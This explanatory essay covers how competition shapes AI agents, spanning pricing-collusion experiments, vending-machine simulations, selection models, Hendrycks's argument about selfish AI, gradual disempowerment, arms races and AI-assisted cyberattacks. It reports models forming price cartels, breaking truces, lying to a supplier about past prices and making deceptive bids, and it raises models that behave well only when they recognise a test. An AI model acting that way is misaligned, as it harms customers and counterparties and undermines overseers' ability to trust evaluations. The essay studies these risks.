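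AI agents don't need to reason alike to collude, as the pairing of a large model with a small one shows. Shared goals and data may matter more. In a recent settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, the US Department of Justice targeted the use of competitors' private data and did not need to show that the landlords' software reasoned alike.

### Cartels among vending machines

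The agents in these experiments could only set prices. Agents have more freedom in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which several models run vending machines at the same location for a year. They can email one another, negotiate with suppliers and choose their stock.

Many of them have used this freedom to fix prices. Futurism reported an early case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its rivals. Claude Opus 4.8 did so less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, a month later, was the only one of three models to start a price-fixing scheme in the arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

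The cartels were often short-lived. In one game (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026), the models all paid $1.50 for a bottled drink, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

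The models' goal helps to explain why they broke their promises. TechRepublic reports that each model's mission was to make more money than the others. A cartel that raises everyone's profit equally does not improve anyone's rank, so the best move is to talk the others into a high price and then undercut it. An agent that sought only profit, as in the pricing experiments, would have more reason to keep its promises.

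Newer models have behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. This is good evidence that making agents more capable does not inevitably lead them to collude, though it comes from only four games among the three newer models.

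They still cheated their suppliers, and training to win may encourage this behavior. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

A model that refuses to collude may still keep prices high without an explicit agreement. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, it answered no and described price coordination as illegal and unethical. In the experiment, GPT-4 agents never discussed prices with each other, so a lawyer would not easily recognise their behaviour as collusion, but customers still paid more.

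Buyers can have agents too, and price competition only works if those agents compare offers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses and deal with the businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than good quality. Even without collusion, a seller in such a market has little reason to cut its price and a strong reason to spend money on answering a moment sooner than its rivals. That money is wasted if every seller does the same.

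### Who pays

The two sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where charging $1.92 is cooperating and undercutting is defecting. Unlike cooperation between Bill and Rose, which leaves nobody else worse off, cooperation between sellers harms their customers by more than the sellers gain. Keppo and colleagues' two patient agents reached a price of $1.80. At that price, the demand formula implies that the sellers together gain about $21 per round compared with the competitive outcome, and the customers lose about $29. Part of that loss comes from customers paying more, and the rest comes from people who would have bought at the competitive price of $1.47 but now buy nothing. Of the 100 potential customers, 82 buy something, down from 94.

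Collusion is worse when the sellers choose their price badly. At GPT-5-mini's price of $2.31, only 36 of the 100 customers buy. Customers lose about $60 per round, and the two sellers together gain just $3.

It is unknown how much of this has reached real customers. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too new to have produced much public data. Real sellers also face new entrants, changing costs and customers who remember a bad deal, all of which the simulated market leaves out.

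The remedy for collusion between pricing agents is more competition, which can come from more sellers, different pricing systems, less sharing of competitors' data, or a shopping platform that lists cheaper offers first. This differs from a race that makes AI less safe, where the public would benefit if the rivals held back together. Laws written against price cartels can also obstruct agreements on safety.

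One simple option is to instruct the agents to avoid collusion. When Keppo and colleagues did this, two patient GPT-5-mini agents dropped their price from $2.31 to $1.04. But at that price each seller would earn about $2 per round, a tenth of what it would make under ordinary competition, so no business would choose to give the instruction. A regulator would also find it hard to check whether a business had given it.

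## What competition selects for

Competition affects which agents exist as well as how they act. For example, a business that ordered its pricing agents not to collude would usually earn less than rivals that didn't. If businesses drop practices that lose them money, such orders will become rare, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

Many people in AI know this idea from "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander collected cases in which rivals give up something they all value because those who refuse fall behind and drop out. He took Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* recounts that picturing the system as an agent is meant to make it obvious that nobody is in charge of it.

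AI Impacts gives an example involving wages. Shoppers don't compare prices very closely, so companies have some room to treat their employees well. If AI tools compared every price for shoppers, only the cheapest seller might survive, and many workers could end up with worse jobs so that customers could save a little.

### How a small advantage spreads

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems differ in their training and instructions, developers copy and build on what has worked, and some systems win more customers than others.

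Suppose 10% of the sales agents in a market exaggerate, and a buyer choosing between an exaggerator and an honest agent picks the exaggerator 56 times in 100. Suppose also that businesses copy agents in proportion to their sales. The ratio of exaggerators to honest agents starts at 10 to 90, and each round of copying multiplies it by 56/44, or about 1.27. After ten rounds, exaggerators make up 55% of the market, and after twenty, 93%.

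How fast exaggerators spread depends on how the copying works. If agents instead meet in random pairs and a copy of the winner replaces the loser of each contest, exaggerators reach only 26% after ten rounds and pass half in the nineteenth. A small advantage still lets them take over, but people have more time to notice.

The general formula is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in a trait's average from one round to the next:

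change = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its copies. In the sales example the copies are exact, so the second term is zero. The covariance in the first round is 0.1 × 0.9 × (56 − 44) = 1.08 and the average w is 45.2, so the share of exaggerators rises by 1.08 / 45.2 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

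The first term requires only a correlation with success, so a trait that doesn't affect success can still spread or disappear if it tends to occur with one that does. The second term covers any changes during copying, including retraining by developers.

### Selection for cheapness

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran this process with real agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

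In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In another, errors were free but each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote cost 1 unit. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, and its prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In a third, neutral version, two agents chosen at random were replaced each round. The agents never learned the rules or their results, so they could not adapt on purpose.

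| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

In the second market, selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Nothing in the market rewarded the mistakes themselves. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

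The neutral version makes the experiment convincing because, without it, readers could easily have credited selection with the whole rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%. Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, perhaps because rewording tends to make prompts more elaborate, although with ten runs this could be chance.

The same process produced good agents in one market and useless ones in the other. With the fine, which works like a buyer who checks every answer, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market where buyers care about both cost and accuracy, as most real buyers do. The risk of getting useless agents is greatest where the cost is easy to see and nobody checks the quality.

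### Moloch's Bargain

In the best-known experiment on this subject, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source.

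For each item, a model wrote two drafts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the drafts and each picked one. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the draft that the majority preferred. In the other method, text feedback, it also learned to predict the comments.

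El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check texts about 1,024 new items per task for harmful content. In the table, the first figure after training is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Share of texts with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.69% | 30.01%, 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45%, 24.97% |
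| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |

Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The most quoted figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This was Qwen's increase, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell, even though its posts became more popular.

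The abstract also makes the trade-off look simpler than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure means that Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning beat the untrained version in 56.3% of comparisons. That method raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Text feedback raised it by 14.0% but increased sales slightly less.

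Some of the labels are also harsh. The test for disinformation flags any number missing from the source, even a true one. It did catch a real error in a post about a bombing, where the trained model changed the death toll from 78 to 80. The test for populism looks for phrases such as "fight for the people", which are common in campaign speeches and not necessarily false.

El and Zou also tested sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), the same advantage the exaggerators have in the example above. The training evidently did more than exploit a quirk of the simulated customers.

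The extra deception looks more like a by-product of the training than the source of its success. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total. Even if each extra one had turned a certain loss into a sale, together they would explain only 0.3 percentage points of a sales gain of about 6. For Qwen, rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by more than half but barely increased sales. If the deception is a by-product, a company could filter out the misleading pitches and keep most of the commercial benefit.

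### Rivalry or approval

The training compared two drafts from the same model and involved no rival, so a monopolist that wanted more appealing advertisements could use the same method. Training on human approval was already known to produce sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen drafts, so some of the change may have come from fine-tuning itself. It is therefore better evidence about optimising for approval than about competition. Rivalry matters at an earlier stage, because it gives a company a reason to train its models this way and puts it at a disadvantage if it doesn't.

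El and Zou checked their results with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' win rates rose by similar or larger amounts. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Disinformation on social media rose in only one of four cases.

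Later experiments test related claims without repeating the training. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents from six models bid for contracts. A client agent chose the winner but could not check the bidders' claims. After one session, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its strategy. The agents were not told to deceive. Their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of GPT-5's turns that contained a deception rose from 64% to 78%.

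Ying and colleagues tested only one revision per agent, which can't establish their claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace. They also had hardly any honest bidders for comparison, because agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before revising anything. Some agents had guidance to favour honesty. With that guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract but still made more than five deceptive claims per session. The revised bids may have won because they were more persuasive in general.

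The kind of pressure also seems to matter. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), three models had to earn "karma" points in a simulation. A higher target alone raised the study's measure of harm by 9.3 percentage points on average, about as much as mild competition did. Most of the effect appeared when the prompt added that agents who missed the target would be removed. Adding a history of losses and some blame made no further difference. This suggests that competing for survival is more dangerous than competing for a bonus. A cleaner test of rivalry would train one model to beat a competitor and another to please the same audience without one.

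### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He reasons that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, that selection tends to favour selfishness, and that competition between companies and between armed forces may cause selection to shape these systems more than their designers' intentions do.

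Competition favors agents with fewer scruples because scruples remove options. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, as well as some profitable things that are illegal. Competition also favors self-preservation. A system that has become entangled in a company's daily work is more likely to be running a year later than one that is easy to switch off.

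Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate would protect humans from AI. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and far more capable AI systems might need nothing from people. Favouring relatives would lead AI systems to help each other. Because AI generations can be very short, selection could produce in hours changes that take many thousands of years in biology. Hendrycks also argues that a few developers building unselfish systems would not solve the problem, because less scrupulous systems would outcompete theirs.

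The argument from options leaves out the buyer. A company has little use for an agent that deceives it, and will choose another if it finds out. Buyers select directly for agents that are loyal to them. An agent that cheats its owner's customers may still spread, but one that cheats its owner may not, unless the owner cannot tell. Much of what Hendrycks describes is therefore an externality, which is still harmful but a more familiar problem than machines that serve only themselves.

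The main published reply to Hendrycks is that developers do the selecting. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that Hendrycks's case is "not compelling as it stands". The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* he expects developers to select for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive race. But in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he grants that Darwinian selection reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures and would work in computers too.

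So the dispute is about who controls the copying. In an abstract posted by The Living Library under the title *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people decide what counts as fit and which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Today's frontier models are much closer to the breeder scenario, since companies decide what to train and release. System prompts and agents built on open-weight models are easier for anyone to copy and change.

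Even deliberate breeding can produce unwanted traits. Breeding dogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe, much as the charge per token produced agents that could not do arithmetic. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Hendrycks cites Volkswagen, whose cars used software to detect emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. Safety tests may likewise favour models that behave well when they recognise that they are being tested.

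In the sales example, if developers find and remove a fraction q of the exaggerators each round, the ratio of exaggerators to other systems is multiplied by (1 − q) × 56/44, so the trait dies out if q is above about 21%. Developers could plausibly manage that for a fault that shows up in ordinary use, but perhaps not for one that appears only when nobody is checking.

Buyers can help keep sellers honest. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, ran 7,391 games in which a selling agent advised a buyer. Recommending every item raised sales by 19% of the maximum when the buyer still had reason to follow the advice, and lowered them by about 7% of the maximum when the buyer did not. Purchases also declined more over time than they did under honest advice. A seller who depends on repeat business has some reason to be honest, but one who meets each customer only once would learn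 to exaggerate.

Reputation alone may not be enough to keep sellers honest. In the simulated shops of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), some deception persisted when buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations. Adding warrants, a kind of guarantee for sellers' claims, nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or financial distress. But during a price war, deception returned to about its level in the markets without warrants, so price competition can weaken this safeguard.

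The law can also change what wins. US law already bans deceptive business practices, and a penalty that removes more than 21% of exaggerators per round would reverse selection in the example, just as a developer's correction would. Private rules can have a similar effect. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, the company's system rejected the job as unsafe but allowed training for sales and social media. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) focuses on another party with this power, the operator of an online marketplace, who can set penalties but can't alter the sellers' models.

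### Organisations that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that competition could reduce human influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, quit or refuse to cooperate, which gives them influence beyond their votes.

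As AI becomes cheaper and better than human labour, an organisation that keeps people in its decisions will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so each organisation has a reason to hand a few more decisions to AI. Hendrycks describes how this might happen inside a company. At first managers check everything an AI system produces, but after months without a mistake they check less, and eventually they give it open-ended goals and a budget.

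Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce each other. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence the state. People may end up unable to reverse the process, even though no single step looks like a takeover. Oil states are a partial precedent, because their governments can fund themselves from oil and so depend less on taxpayers' consent.

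In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give an economic reason why checking would decline. The cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. A growing number of tasks are therefore cheap for AI to do but too expensive to check. A company that uses AI for them anyway keeps the profit, while the risk from hidden errors spreads to everyone else. Companies also automate the junior work through which future experts would have learned to spot mistakes. Using AI to check AI helps less than it seems to, because the checker may miss the same errors.

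One reply is that people can have influence without being needed. Retired people do no paid work, but they own property and vote, and governments try hard not to offend them. If AI makes an economy much richer, citizens could own shares in the companies or tax them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that courts and governments have to enforce those rights, and that their willingness may depend on needing the public.

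AI could also give ordinary people more influence. An AI assistant that acted in its user's interests could read every contract and planning notice, and help large groups organise. If ordinary people get assistants about as capable as those of the organisations they deal with, this is a good reason to expect less disempowerment than a simple extrapolation implies. But better advice doesn't remove the pressure on each organisation to delegate to AI when its rivals do.

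Companies may also limit how much they delegate to AI, since handing over decisions too early will lead to expensive mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to verify AI's work to become a competitive advantage, and they want liability rules that stop reckless companies from undercutting careful ones. Neither verification nor liability would do much about a slow loss of human influence, which harms no particular customer and gives nobody grounds to sue.

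The central question is whether institutions keep serving people they no longer need, and the evidence is thin and mixed. Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and it remains one. This suggests rights established beforehand can survive a new source of wealth. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so the case doesn't fully test what happens when a state can do without its people.

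## When competition becomes an arms race

Selection works even when rivals ignore each other, but in an arms race each side watches the other closely and builds up in response, because relative position is what counts. A competition is an arms race only if each side is responding to the other, the build-up is unusually fast, and the aim is to get ahead, or at least not to fall behind.

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace defined arms races partly by how fast military spending grows. According to Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal and expected more than 10% in an arms race. He also required that the pressure to spend come from the rivalry rather than from domestic politics, and that the two states have roughly comparable capabilities. Other scholars use different thresholds or none.

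### Similar kinds of competition

Market competition has a different aim from an arms race. An airline buys planes to carry passengers, and it would buy more to carry a rival's passengers if that rival went bankrupt. A navy in an arms race would build fewer ships if the enemy stopped building.

An arms race has no finish line, so the leader has to defend its lead for as long as the rivalry lasts. A race with a finish line, such as the race to patent a drug, ends when somebody wins. In that kind of race, a competitor that falls far behind may give up, and one with a long lead can relax.

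In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The dilemma is distinct from an arms race, but it can cause one even when both sides want only protection. Neither side can be sure that the other's new weapons are for defence, so each arms in response.

Scharre cites a reply by Charles Glaser, another political scientist, that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides with the same balance of power and less money, or with a worse kind of war. In the First World War, for example, Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies suffered as a result, and neither gained a significant advantage.

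In Red Queen competition, everyone has to keep improving just to stay level. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed it in 1973 to explain why old species seem no safer from extinction than young ones: their predators, prey and parasites keep evolving too. This kind of competition can continue indefinitely at a steady pace, and nobody has to target a particular rival.

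### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, worked out between the world wars when an arms race levels off and when it runs away. Let x and y be two states' levels of armament, and x′ and y′ the speed at which those levels change:

x′ = ay − mx + g

y′ = bx − ny + h

The terms ay and bx are each state's reaction to the other's arms. The terms mx and ny are fatigue, the restraining effect of cost, which grows with a state's own arms. The constants g and h are grievances, or any other reasons to arm that don't depend on what the other side has. If mn is greater than ab, fatigue outweighs reaction and the two states settle at a stable level. If ab is greater, and both have some reason to arm, their arms grow without limit.

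Two identical states with m = n = g = h = 1 would each settle at an arms level of 1 if they ignored each other (a = b = 0). With a = b = 0.5 and equal arms, the equation for either state becomes x′ = 1 − 0.5x, so each settles at 2. Each then has twice the arms but gains no advantage over the other, so the extra 1 is waste. With a = b = 1.2, the equation becomes x′ = 1 + 0.2x, and growth never stops. If the unit of time is a year and both start from nothing, each has about 32 after ten years and 268 after twenty.

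These two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, each state has an arms level of 0.79 in the stable case and 1.11 in the runaway one. Even in the stable case, which eventually settles at 2, arms grow by 61% in the second year, and growth does not fall below Wallace's 10% until the fifth. Fast growth can therefore mean that two rivals are adjusting to each other and will soon stop.

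One state can stop the spiral on its own by reacting less. If one side keeps a reaction of 1.2 and the other lowers its own to 0.5, the product ab is 0.6 and their arms levels settle at 5.5 and 3.75. The state that holds back ends up with fewer arms, which may be why it is hard to persuade states to do so. Cheaper arms can start a spiral. With a = b = 0.5, cutting both states' fatigue from 1 to 0.4 turns the stable case into a runaway one. AI could have this effect wherever it makes a build-up cheaper, and so could investors willing to fund years of losses.

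Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. In the model, the two states never look ahead, negotiate or run out of money.

### The cost of staying level

Economists often measure waste with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Several rivals compete for a prize, each wins with a probability equal to its share of everyone's spending, and the losers don't get their money back. With N equal rivals and a prize of V, each spends V × (N − 1) / N² in equilibrium. For a prize of 100, this gives:

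| Rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When two rivals each spend 25, each wins half the time and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. If one spent 20 instead, it would win 44% of the time and expect 24.4. If it spent 30, it would win 55% of the time and expect 24.5. So neither gains by changing what it spends. If both spent 1, each would still win half the time and would expect 49. But against a rival that spends 1, the best choice is to spend 9 and win 90% of the time. As more rivals join, each spends less, but their total spending rises until it nearly equals the prize.

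Tullock's rivals sometimes respond to a build-up by spending less. If one of the two raised its spending from 25 to 60, the other would do best to cut its own to about 17, because the prize would no longer justify spending as much. In Richardson's equations, more arms on one side always push the other to arm more. Real rivals may do either, and a state that fears for its survival is less likely to back off than a company that can try another market.

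The model assumes that spending has no value beyond its effect on who wins. This assumption fits battleships and lobbying better than data centres, which can do useful work for customers no matter who is ahead.

### Spending on computing power

Companies' spending on computing power easily passes the speed test, although Wallace chose the 10% threshold with armies in mind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of $32.3 billion in 2023, $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, increases of 63% and then 74%. Most of the money went into servers and data centres. The Goldman Sachs estimate for the whole industry, more than $7 trillion over five years, averages more than $1.4 trillion a year.

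It is harder to show that companies are responding to each other. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. His statement is consistent with an arms race, but also with ordinary customer demand, which cloud companies have often said they cannot build fast enough to meet. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, leans towards the market explanation. It notes that profit drives the companies, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. It also warns that there are enough statistics on AI for "an artful selection" to support any story about who is winning.

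The airline example suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If one large company cancelled its data centres while demand held up, a rival building for customers would build more, to serve those the company no longer could, while a rival building to keep up with competitors would build less.

The same spending can be both real demand and part of a race. Frontier companies rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. When one of them rents more to train a bigger model than its competitors, the cloud company sees an ordinary customer, but some of the spending may be part of a Tullock contest. The waste is only the part that customers outside the race would not have paid for. If they would have paid for 80% of the new capacity anyway, the waste is 20% of the bill. The boom is probably a mixture of real demand and a race, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of it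 is waste.

### Military AI

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues that military AI competition does not qualify as an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. The United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions of comparable capabilities and interdependent policies, but their spending is too low to qualify. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the defence budget. He called the contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the side whose organisations can put the technology to use.

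A share of the budget measures the size of spending, though, while the test is about its growth. From a share of 1%, spending on AI could double four years in a row without adding 10% to the total budget in any year, so Wallace's test would miss a fast race in a technology that is still cheap. Scharre also argues that counting private investment would not strengthen the case for an arms race, because most of it doesn't go into weapons. That point was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because Hegseth's order to bring the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days turns private spending into military capability that barely shows up in a defence budget.

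American politicians want to be ahead of China in AI. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation", and cites Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans under the control of Chinese AI. These statements are good evidence of what these politicians want, but weaker evidence that either country is matching the other's build-up.

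Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, take the opposite view to Scharre and write that arms race dynamics are "already observable". They point to the spread of battle-tested AI capabilities and to knowledge sharing among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Both views could be right, because Scharre is describing how much armies spend and they are describing how armies learn from and react to each other. Scharre also accepts the term in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey, since two armies may each keep automating to match the other's speed without either gaining a lasting advantage. He worries, too, that talk of an arms race will push armies to field AI before they have tested it properly.

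### Attack and defence in computer security

Attackers and defenders in computer security respond to each other more directly than companies or armies do. When defenders repair one weakness, attackers look for another, and defenders learn from each attack what to repair. They also share tools, and much of the software behind the recent attacks was first built to help with red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find the weak points. As in the security dilemma, tools made for protection have left others less safe.

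Defenders moved first in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform attack and defence within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had issued patches (repairs to their programs) at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

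In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that AI agents were faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without such tools, learned at once from failures and cost little to run. The agents were easy to detect because they produce so much traffic, though the officials warned that future tools might be stealthier. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the officials judged that good ordinary practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen.

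A week later the NCSC issued a sharper warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours.

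On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of largely automated campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order has the agency use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term does not refer specifically to AI that is smarter than people. The FBI did not identify the victims or the attackers. That same week CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

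The size of the rise is uncertain because these warnings don't include a count, and officials who have started to look for AI in attacks will find more of it. The rise itself is much less uncertain, since the British warning came partly from staff who handle the incidents.

Whether the competition between banks and thieves is an arms race depends on the criteria used. Each side is responding to the other, and both have sped up. But their aims differ, because a thief wants the bank's money rather than better software than the bank has. Red Queen competition describes it better, since a defender that stops improving falls behind. Richardson's remedy, in which a state can calm an arms race by reacting less, also fails here, because a bank that repaired fewer flaws would only attract more thieves.

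### Outages and hurried patches

In November 2026 a string of outages drew attention to how speed can hurt the defenders. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected explanations for the outages in an Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | In part, a failed server upgrade, later traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
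| 13 November | US air traffic, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the aviation agency's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency |

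The NSA's outage is the only one that a named official has tied to security patches. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency's own account is compatible with Clayton's but does not confirm it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues add that the PHP patching caused some other limited outages and delays.

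Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but it did not say what the network fix was for, so it could have been a security patch. Even if it was, it would be a poor example of haste, because Microsoft had been rolling it out since the summer. The explanations for the other four outages don't mention a security patch. Derek Johnson (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appeared to have partly caused the outages. So far, one of the six cases in the table supports this claim.

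The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Intruders did breach an unclassified CIA system, and the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident, but neither Skinner nor Grantham-Philips and colleagues attribute either event to AI.

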